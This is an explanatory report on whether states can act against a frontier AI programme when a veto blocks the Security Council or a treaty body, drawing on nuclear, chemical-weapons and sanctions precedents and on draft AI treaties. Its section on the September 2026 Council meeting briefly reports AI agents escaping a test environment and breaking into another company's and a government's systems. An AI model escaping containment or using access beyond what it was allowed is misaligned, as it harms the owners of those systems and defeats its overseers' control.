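# Can a coalition of states stop an AI programme when a veto blocks the responsible international body?

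## What a veto blocks, and what rules now govern AI programmes

Some proposals for controlling frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at any given time, rely on an international body that can rule that a state has broken an agreed limit and order it to stop. If the body's voting rules give a state a veto, the power to block a collective decision alone, that state can protect its own AI programme or an ally's. The best-known veto is held by each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

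When a veto blocks the responsible body, other states can still form a coalition, a group that acts together without a binding decision of that body. A coalition can investigate on its own, impose sanctions, withhold computer chips, intercept cargo, or resort to sabotage or armed force. States have tried all of these against nuclear or chemical weapons programmes, sometimes lawfully and sometimes not. There is much less precedent for AI. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, but there is no public record of a coalition trying to stop a particular AI programme outright. There also appears to be no binding treaty that limits frontier AI. Applying the law to an AI programme therefore means extending rules that states wrote for other things, or consulting published drafts that so far bind nobody.

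### How the Security Council decides

The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that nearly every state has joined, gives the Council fifteen members: the five permanent ones and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27, each member has one vote. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members, while all other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members".

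According to the United Nations' *voting system* page, a permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text passes if nine members still vote for it, although the voting rule, read literally, would require all five permanent members to vote yes. Nine votes in favour and six abstentions are therefore enough, even if all five permanent members abstain, but a vote of fourteen to one fails if the one is a permanent member. Any seven members can also block a text by withholding their votes, because that leaves only eight.

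Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement and mostly lets the Council make recommendations. Abstention is not required under Chapter VII, which contains the Council's coercive powers, so a permanent member can veto an order to shut down its own data centre.

Under Chapter VII, the Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can call for provisional measures while it considers what to do (Article 40). It can then order measures short of force, including a complete or partial break in trade, transport and communications (Article 41). If it considers these measures inadequate, it can use air, sea or land forces (Article 42). Under Article 25, all UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions.

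The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Council can act on one without finding that anyone has broken the law. In 2006, in Resolution 1696, it demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which Iran claimed as a right under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The order was binding whatever the treaty allowed. With nine votes and no veto, the Council could in principle make a lawful AI programme unlawful in the same way. No other international body can do that to an unwilling state. This power is the main thing a coalition loses when a permanent member votes no, along with the Council's authority to use force.

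A veto still leaves the coalition some options. A permanent member cannot keep a subject off the Council's agenda by its vote alone, because that decision is procedural. The defeat of a resolution leaves the law unchanged and is not a ruling that the programme is lawful. States also need no resolution for retorsion, which covers unfriendly but lawful acts such as ending aid or refusing an export licence that no treaty requires.

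Force is different because it is banned by default. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids members to threaten or use force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". States generally accept two exceptions. One is authorisation by the Council under Chapter VII, which a veto blocks. The other is self-defence against an armed attack under Article 51, which needs no prior vote. However, it is far from obvious that building an AI system could ever amount to an armed attack.

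### Consensus rules and vetoes inside treaty bodies

The Charter veto applies late, when there is already a threat and a draft order. In a forum that negotiates by consensus, any member can block much earlier, before there is a rule to enforce, and it needs no special status to do so. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has 65 members, and any one of them can hold up a text or even the programme of work. It has negotiated no treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996. The talks on autonomous weapons also run by consensus.

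A treaty can also give its parties a veto in the body that supervises it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear arms, had a commission of the two parties that could decide nothing unless both agreed. It is hard to see how else a two-party commission could have worked. The drafters of an AI treaty with many parties could choose a different rule, but they might still give the leading AI powers a veto to persuade them to join. A veto could then block any decision to respond, even to a clear breach of a clear limit.

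A coalition's options depend on the kind of veto it faces. Charter amendments need ratification by all five permanent members, so the Security Council's voting rule is unlikely to change if one of them objects. When a veto blocks a consensus forum, states can leave and negotiate elsewhere. A veto in a treaty body is the easiest to avoid, but only while the treaty is still being drafted.

If a coalition leaves a forum to escape an obstructive state and writes a treaty without it, the new treaty will not bind that state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their nuclear arsenals do not breach it. States that join a treaty may also be able to leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice, and North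 Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of general state practice, does bind states that have not joined a treaty, but there is no settled practice on AI training from which such a rule could have grown.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

The laws that refer to the size of a training run are domestic or regional. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size). California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Both laws require measures such as risk assessment and incident reporting, but neither forbids a developer to train a model above its threshold. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the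 rule of law. It sets no limit on computation and does not cover national defence.

The Security Council held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025, according to Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. France convened another on 23 September 2026. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the ambassadors at the meeting.

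The meeting was a briefing, with speeches but no vote, so no permanent member had to show how it would vote on a binding text. The speeches still give some indication.

The American statement was the bluntest. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejecting outright any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". (The Trump administration now uses "superintelligence", or SI, for AI in general.) He told other governments to legislate for their own people, and MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he also ruled out "a global regulator". The United States would very likely veto any resolution that would cap frontier training everywhere. Its response to a resolution aimed at one other country's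 programme is less clear, because a government can reject global governance and still want a rival stopped.

Russia's deputy representative wanted states to decide controls at the national level and any dialogue to be intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). This position was less outspoken than the American one, but a negotiation on those terms would give every participant a veto. France urged states to write common rules within the UN framework. In the *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), the British foreign secretary spoke of working towards "a single set of global principles and standards" and of making AI central to Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that has no power to bind anyone.

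China is harder to place. A few days later, its foreign ministry said it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At the Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation. He also attacked major powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. A group of states that withholds chips from a country to stop its AI programme would fit his description of a clique. These statements do not commit China to accept a limit on its own training runs.

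Outside the Council, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration that week that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre (2026) notes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. The signatories did not agree to an inspection regime or a cap.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held a first dialogue on AI in September within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, they announced a standing dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) prints the two governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses the term "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott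 Bessent, said the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. The two governments set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*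 (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Even taken at face value, the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI and does not restrict the training of AI systems.

Still, the dialogue could remove two of the five possible vetoes if the United States and China came to agree that a third country's AI programme was dangerous. Agreeing on that would go far beyond setting up a channel for incident warnings, and the other three permanent members could still veto action.

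### Weapons programmes and training programmes

"Stopping an AI programme" can mean stopping a weapon or stopping the training of a model, and the law treats them very differently.

A weapons programme is unlawful if the state has joined a treaty that bans the weapon, or if the Council has ordered that state to stop. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any method, so a party that uses an AI model to design one is already in breach. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council for a ban on using AI for this purpose. For the convention's parties, such a ban would mostly restate an existing duty. But the convention has no inspectorate to check compliance, so a new agreement would perhaps add most by providing for inspections.

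No comparable treaty bans AI weapons as a class, and building an autonomous drone or an AI system for cyberattacks is generally not a breach of international law. An army that uses one must still obey the law of armed conflict, for example by not directing attacks at civilians. Parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

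A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can take place entirely inside one country, on chips the developer owns. No treaty forbids a training run of any size, and the Security Council has never called one a threat to the peace.

A coalition's lawyers would probably invoke an older rule from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Applying this rule to AI is less far-fetched than it once was. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. If a government knows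 that a developer's models keep doing this abroad and takes no reasonable steps to stop it, an injured state could argue that the government has broken the rule. But that argument depends on harm that crosses a border and on what the government knew about it. It would be of little use against a large run that has hurt nobody yet, which is the kind that a coalition worried about loss of control would want to stop.

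### One training run in three countries

Suppose a cluster with the computing capacity of 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips (100,000 H100-equivalents) carries out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes weeks. Suppose also that a treaty forbids runs of this size without a licence from its council, and that no licence has been granted. No such treaty is now in force. What the rest of the world may do depends heavily on where the cluster is.

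- In a treaty party, the run is a breach, and the other parties can demand that it stop. A veto may still get in the way, either in the treaty's council, if the drafters put one there, or in the Security Council, if the other parties take the matter to it and the state has a friend among the five.
- In a non-party that a permanent member protects, the same run breaches nothing. Only the Security Council could forbid it, and the protector votes no. The coalition has to work with whatever it may lawfully do to a state that has broken no rule.
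- In a permanent member, the state can defeat any Chapter VII resolution itself. It is also a nuclear power, and quite possibly a maker of the chips or models that the coalition depends on. If it has joined the treaty the run is a breach, and if it has not there is none, but the Council cannot compel it to stop in either situation.

The purpose of the run can change these answers. If the non-party belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention and trains the model to develop a biological weapon, it breaches that convention, and the other parties to it have a legal complaint that the size of the run alone would not give them.

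## Voting rules that remove or reverse the veto

The drafters of a new treaty can remove the veto by letting a majority decide, so that no state can block a decision alone. Or they can reverse the veto's effect by changing what happens when the members fail to agree. For example, if sanctions return unless the members vote to keep them lifted, a state that blocks the vote brings the sanctions back. Under either design, a state that loses the vote can still continue its AI programme.

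### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. On 14 June Bernard Baruch presented the American plan in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

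Most of this came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department had issued that March. According to OSTI's *International Control*, the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added punishment for five offences, including possessing a bomb and seizing one of the Authority's plants. Another offence, operating a dangerous project without a licence or in breach of its terms, is the closest to an unlicensed training run. A state could commit it long before it had a weapon.

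Baruch wanted atomic energy exempted from the Security Council veto: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Penalties would have needed only a simple majority, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

His main argument was that there would be too little time for a long debate about punishment. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The argument is stronger for AI because the 10^26 FLOP run in this report's example takes weeks.

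Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled that Gromyko had proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* traces the Soviet response through documents from Stalin's files. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then suggested permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But Molotov wanted to put this control inside the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

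The Soviet Union had good reason to fear majority voting. At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for its report, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could expect to lose a vote on penalties by a similar margin.

The report kept Baruch's rule. The Security Council's unanimity rule "shall have no relation to the work of the international control agency", according to an extract in a document from the National Library of New Zealand. The commission never specified how the agency and the Council would relate to each other, according to a note in the same document. In the account given in *1946*, Columbia Journalism School's collection of press reports from that year, the agency would report serious violations to the treaty's members and to the United Nations.

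The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto meant the plan would not pass. Removing the veto required the consent of a state that would lose it. In 1948 the US State Department gave its delegation a partial workaround. If the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on the commission's reports, a friendly member should propose a very short one that only sent the reports to the General Assembly. The Americans would argue that this second resolution was procedural and so could not be vetoed. This could keep the subject under discussion, but it could not create the Authority.

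The veto clause may not have caused the plan to fail. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. If he was right, the Soviet Union would probably also have refused a version that kept the veto. The episode is better evidence that a state determined to have a technology will reject effective control than that the voting rule was decisive.

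Another weakness of Baruch's clause was that it might have been hard to enforce. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic" as soon as he had finished speaking, according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. One reason, according to Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, was that a state prepared to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too, whatever it had signed. A majority could have given the other states legal authority to punish the Soviet Union, but they might still have had to go to war to do it.

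### Majority voting and the way back to the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, makes decisions by majority vote, so no single member of its Board of Governors can block a decision to protect itself or an ally. But the Board has none of the Security Council's coercive powers. If it wants a state to face binding sanctions, it has to refer the case to the Council, where the veto applies.

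A referral can still lead to action when no permanent member objects. The Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. North Korea kept its weapons, so a referral may not stop a programme even when no member uses its veto.

Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention's Executive Council can recommend measures to the parties, including sanctions, and takes serious cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

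An AI agency built on this model could establish that a treaty party had carried out a forbidden training run, whichever states were its allies. This finding would be useful even if a veto then blocked a binding order to shut down the cluster, because other governments could cite it when imposing their own sanctions.

### Two versions of one AI agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, have published two versions of a draft agreement. One is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Neither has legal force. Both would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP,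 and the run in this report's example is a hundred times the limit. Much of the wording is identical, but the voting rules are very different.

The book's version has a fifteen-member Executive Council with a similar composition to the Security Council. The Security Council's five permanent members each have a seat, and the other parties elect ten members for two-year terms. Every member has one vote and nobody has a veto. A majority can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. A majority can also find a violation, demand that a state give up its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective action, the draft's term for coercive steps up to military force. Appointing or recalling the agency's director-general, or granting an exemption from the training limits, requires a two-thirds majority.

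A challenge inspection needs a majority of the whole council, which is eight votes, so the ten elected members can order one even if all five permanent members vote no. Changes to the technical limits need a majority of members "present and voting", with a quorum of ten. Six votes could then be enough, or fewer if some members abstain. To block a decision by staying away, the five permanent members would need a sixth member to join them, because the other ten would still make a quorum.

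A lone objector keeps some power in this version. The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors, so a government could delay an inspection by rejecting names. The agency and the parties would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should reduce such delays somewhat. Any party, however small, can also block an amendment by voting against it. Changing the voting procedure requires an amendment, so a permanent member that later wanted a veto would need every other party to accept it.

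The speed is closer to what Baruch wanted. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If 24 hours of talks produce no consensus on a matter of substance, the council votes. The state must open the suspected site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. Without delays, inspectors could arrive about a week after the first complaint.

That might be just in time. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 FLOP if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum. At a perhaps more realistic 40 per cent of that maximum, it would take about a month.

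The version by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of two, the United States and China. All "proactive" decisions require consensus, including ordering a challenge inspection, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. The council can also amend the agreement by consensus. Other parties can make suggestions, and the council can invite some of them to join its debates, but they have no vote. The council can admit new members, and each would also have a veto unless the rule changed.

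The table shows what each council could do about the training run in the three cases.

| Where the run takes place | Fifteen-seat council | US-China council |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty party | Eight votes are enough to order an inspection. A permanent member that protects the state has one vote and can lose. | Both must agree. If either protects the state, no decision passes. France, Russia and the United Kingdom have no vote. |
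| A non-party that a permanent member protects | Eight votes can propose an inspection, but the state has not agreed to let anyone in. | The same limit applies. If the protector is the United States or China, even the proposal fails. |
| A permanent member that has joined | It has one vote. Eight of the other fourteen members can decide against it. | The United States and China can each block a decision about themselves. Together they can decide against any of the other three. |

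A permanent member that has not joined is in the same position as any other non-party. Majority voting therefore helps most in the first case, and in the third if the permanent member has joined, but it helps little in the second.

Five states have a veto in the Security Council, but under the US-China version only the United States and China would have one. This could work well against a run in a third country that neither of them wanted to protect. It would be no improvement against a run in the United States or China, where, according to the proposal, most frontier development takes place.

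Scher and colleagues made this choice because the United States and China are indispensable to any agreement, while other powerful states, including the remaining permanent members, would join only if it suited their security and economic interests. They leave the council's other seats to negotiation. The two governments would also have a partial substitute for a blocked vote, because each would run its own verification and receive everything the technical body learned. China could stop the council from ordering an inspection of a Chinese site, but it could not lawfully stop the technical body from passing on what it already knew.

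### Reversing the default

Even in the US-China version, one of the vetoes restricts the developer. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may begin only when inspectors from both countries have approved it in writing, so either country's inspectors can block it.

The book's version lets a run of this size go ahead if the agency does not respond, whereas the other version does not. Under the book's version, the developer's government reports the run in advance and the agency has 30 days to respond, though it can extend this deadline as often as it likes.

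In general, a veto protects whatever happens when the members take no decision. It therefore protects a programme that continues until they vote to stop it, but it can stop a programme that needs a vote to continue.

The World Trade Organization uses negative consensus, which reverses the ordinary rule that one member's objection blocks a decision. A decision takes effect unless all the members agree to reject it. A state that loses a case cannot block the outcome alone, because it would have to persuade every other member, including the state that won.

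Snapback does something similar with sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from most of the UN's sanctions, and Security Council Resolution 2231 provided for their return. The mechanism rests on the order in which the Council takes its decisions:

1. The Council suspends the sanctions and agrees in the same resolution on the question for any later vote, which is whether the suspension should continue.
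2. If a state entitled to complain believes that the other side has broken the deal, it starts the procedure.
3. The Council can then vote to continue the suspension. As with any substantive decision, this takes nine votes and no veto.
4. If no such resolution passes, the sanctions return.

A permanent member can bring the sanctions back by voting against continued relief, and members that oppose the sanctions can only prevent this by winning that vote. Any of the five permanent members could have vetoed the rule at the start, but it is easier to persuade a state to accept such a rule as part of a deal it wants than to vote against an ally years later.

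The snapback procedure took place in August and September 2025, a couple of months after Israel and the United States had struck Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions returned automatically when the Security Council failed to extend their suspension, and Russia and China could not veto their return. Both refused to recognise the result, however, and the procedure could not make them apply the sanctions. A permanent member of the Security Council that regards sanctions as void has no reason to make its own companies obey them, and it can veto any later resolution meant to tighten enforcement. The effect of the sanctions then depends on how far the target can rely on trade with the states that ignore them.

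### What an AI snapback could restore

A snapback can only restore earlier measures, which in Iran's case were sanctions the Council had adopted. No comparable measures exist for AI, so the parties to a new treaty would first have to agree on restrictions and then suspend or relax them for states that complied.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement that raises its limit on training computation in steps as the risks fall. The parties could reverse the effect of the veto by making each increase temporary, so that the limit dropped back from, say, 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP unless they voted to renew the higher figure. A state worried about safety could then restore the stricter limit by blocking the renewal. By contrast, if the treaty itself expired on a fixed date unless its members extended it, a consensus rule would let the least worried state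 end the limits.

Fixed dates have a drawback, however. Finke warns that developers who expect limits to expire may spend the last months preparing to expand. If a limit were instead raised temporarily, they would have an incentive to finish as much training as possible before the old limit returned.

A snapback rule could also apply to chip supplies. Both versions of the MIRI agreement deny AI chips to states outside it, and a treaty could cut off a party's access after a complaint unless the members vote to maintain it. Exporting governments would still have to enforce the ban, which would affect only future deliveries. A cluster that already had its 100,000 chips could still be used for training.

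Stopping chips that a state already has would require control over the hardware. The notes to the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest chips with locks that need regular approval from several parties to keep working. If the other parties withheld approval, the chips would stop, and nobody would have to send inspectors or aircraft. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to an automatic remedy. But governments would first have to get the chips built and installed, and a state that made its own chips could leave the locks out. Finke assumes for his analysis that the parties have no such power over each other, in which case a state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation.

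No default rule can undo training. If a state finishes training a dangerous model while the restrictions are off, it still has the model when they return. Governments would then have to control how people use the model as well as any further training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

An AI snapback would therefore have to work quickly. If the parties had a month to vote, the training run in the example could end before they decided. They could order the state to pause as soon as a complaint arrived and let it resume only after a vote. The book's version comes close to this by letting the director-general lower the training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A snapback would keep the lower limit unless the council voted to lift it.

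The danger of reversing the veto is that a single accuser would gain the power that a single objector has now. If any party could pause a rival's training by complaining, some would complain in bad faith, and the United States and China would each have an obvious reason to suspect the other of doing so. A treaty could require several complainants or some evidence from the technical body before the pause took effect. Either condition would make abuse harder but would also give the accused state's friends another chance to obstruct.

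### Would powerful states join?

The main objection to all these designs is that powerful states will not join a body they cannot block. A majority rule is of little use if it binds only countries that could not train a frontier model anyway. The American speech at the Security Council in September 2026 suggests that Washington would refuse to join at present. China has been more favourable to a role for the UN, but that does not mean it would let eight other governments order an inspection of a Chinese data centre.

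Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have thought too costly or intrusive. If leaders came to fear AI in the same way, they might care less about keeping a veto. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons, while the five it recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the five permanent members of the Security Council, have no such duty. The states whose position resembled that of the United States and China in AI today therefore gave up much less, which weakens the precedent.

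A right to leave could partly replace the veto, since a government may accept the risk of losing a vote if it can leave afterwards. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, based on how quickly an outsider could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Both MIRI versions require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. It remains exposed to protective action after it leaves. These terms make it harder to leave and start training, but they also remove much of the reassurance an exit clause should give a state that fears being outvoted.

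Drafters could also keep a veto over the rules but remove it from decisions about whether a particular state has broken them. A government would then know what rules it had accepted, but could not block a finding about its own conduct. The book's version partly does this, because amendments need the consent of every party while inspections need eight votes. But a majority of its council can also approve changes to the training limits, so a large AI power could end up under a much stricter limit than the one it had accepted. Requiring that power's consent to any tightening might make the treaty easier to sign, but the same state could then refuse to lower the limit if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

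A narrower change would bar an accused state from voting on its own case, much as the UN Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain under Chapter VI. This would remove one vote from a council of fifteen, but in a council of two it would let the accuser decide alone, and neither the United States nor China is likely to agree to that.

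## Proving a breach when the official inspectors are blocked

A council that decides by majority still needs evidence before it votes. Even if the accused state cannot veto the verdict, it may be able to keep inspectors off its territory, or an ally may end the inspectors' mandate. The coalition then has to gather the evidence itself and persuade other governments to believe it.

### What a coalition has to prove

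The coalition must show that a training run exists, that a particular state carries it out or allows it, and that the run exceeds a limit binding on that state.

Responsibility should be easier to establish than it is for a chemical attack. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, each party must stop anyone within its jurisdiction from training above the limit, so the cluster's location is enough to show which state is responsible, whoever owns it. The accuser does not have to prove intent, because the draft treats unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The size of the run is harder to prove, since nobody outside a data centre can see how many operations its chips have performed. If the run is in a state that has not joined the treaty, there is no breach to prove, and the coalition can only argue that the run is dangerous.

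The amount of evidence a coalition needs depends on whom it must convince. A government can refuse an export licence on suspicion. International fact-finding bodies usually require "reasonable grounds" to believe an allegation, while criminal courts require much more. The International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence before it holds a state responsible for the gravest wrongs. In the *Corfu Channel* case, it accepted that a state shut out of another's territory may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence, provided it leaves no room for reasonable doubt. A coalition that could not enter a data centre would need the court to allow it the same reliance on circumstantial evidence.

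### Chemical attacks in Syria

In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. It ran it with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate, as VOA reported. The OPCW could still establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had used them, according to UN News (2018).

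*OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) describes how Britain and 11 other countries then asked for a special session of the OPCW's members, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators. This was comfortably above the two-thirds majority they needed, but only because abstentions did not count. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, records 26 abstentions. If those had counted, 82 votes out of 132 would have fallen short.

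The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, relies on the members' existing power to oversee the convention and review compliance with it. Russia and Syria called the new team illegal and refused to cooperate with its investigation of the 2018 attack on Douma, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*.

The Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. It establishes facts on "reasonable grounds", as OPCW (2026) explains in the team's fifth report. It cannot force anyone to hand over evidence, convict anyone, or make a final ruling that a state has broken the convention. Member states decide whether there has been a breach and what to do about it.

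Even so, the team can be very specific. The fifth report covers a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples, and examined the remains of the gas cylinder, which the OPCW had held since April 2017. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped it, and named the unit in control. Syria gave them full access to the country only after Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024.

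Between April 2020 and January 2026 the team published five reports that identified who was responsible in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*. After the first report, the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3 to condemn Syria, according to the Washington Examiner's *International chemical weapons watchdog condemns Syria for deadly sarin and chlorine attacks*. In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention. The European Union has imposed sanctions on officials and scientists linked to Assad's chemical weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026).

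None of this made Assad give up his chemical weapons. In 2018 the OPCW's members reasoned that Syria could not have declared and destroyed them all if it was still using them. Inspectors did not confirm this directly until May 2026, when the new government helped them find dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

The General Assembly's mechanism for Syria, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM), has a different purpose. It collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes and prepares files for criminal courts that have jurisdiction, but it cannot prosecute anyone itself. The Assembly created it on 21 December 2016 by 105 votes to 15, with 52 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it, according to Human Rights Watch (2016).

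According to IIIM (2026), the UN's evidence-gathering mechanism for Syria had received 544 requests for help from 17 jurisdictions by 31 January 2026. It had supported 257 investigations by December 2025, and IIIM's *Bulletin N° 14* (2025) mentions French arrest warrants for Assad and former senior officials over chemical attacks. For most of its existence, the mechanism had no access to Syria. Its head first visited Damascus after Assad's fall (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Investigative Team Says Syria’s New Authorities ‘Very Receptive’ to Probe*).

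A similar body for AI could keep logs and testimony safe for years, but it would have few courts to send them to, because exceeding a limit on training, unlike killing civilians with chlorine, is not an international crime. The notes to the book's draft suggest that governments could extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Without such a law, the files would mainly help governments decide on sanctions.

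### North Korea after the Russian veto

The monitoring of sanctions on North Korea is a closer model for a coalition, because states replaced a UN body without using another international organisation. From 2009 a Panel of Experts reported to the Security Council on how well states were enforcing the sanctions. The Council had to renew the panel every year. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed at the end of April.

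The sanctions had no expiry date, so they stayed in force. One state would find it much harder to remove investigators whose mandate also lasted until a vote ended it.

In October 2024 eleven countries formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team: the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. They needed nobody's permission, because states may share and publish what they know. But the team has no UN mandate and cannot require other countries to answer its questions. The old panel had no power to search North Korea either, and relied heavily on information from governments, satellite images and shipping records.

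The team published its first report in May 2025, about seven months after it was formed. The report covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, including arms transfers and the dispatch of more than 11,000 North Korean troops. Russia and North Korea had confirmed the troop deployment a few weeks earlier. A second report, in October 2025, covered North Korean cybercrime and IT workers who take jobs abroad under false identities.

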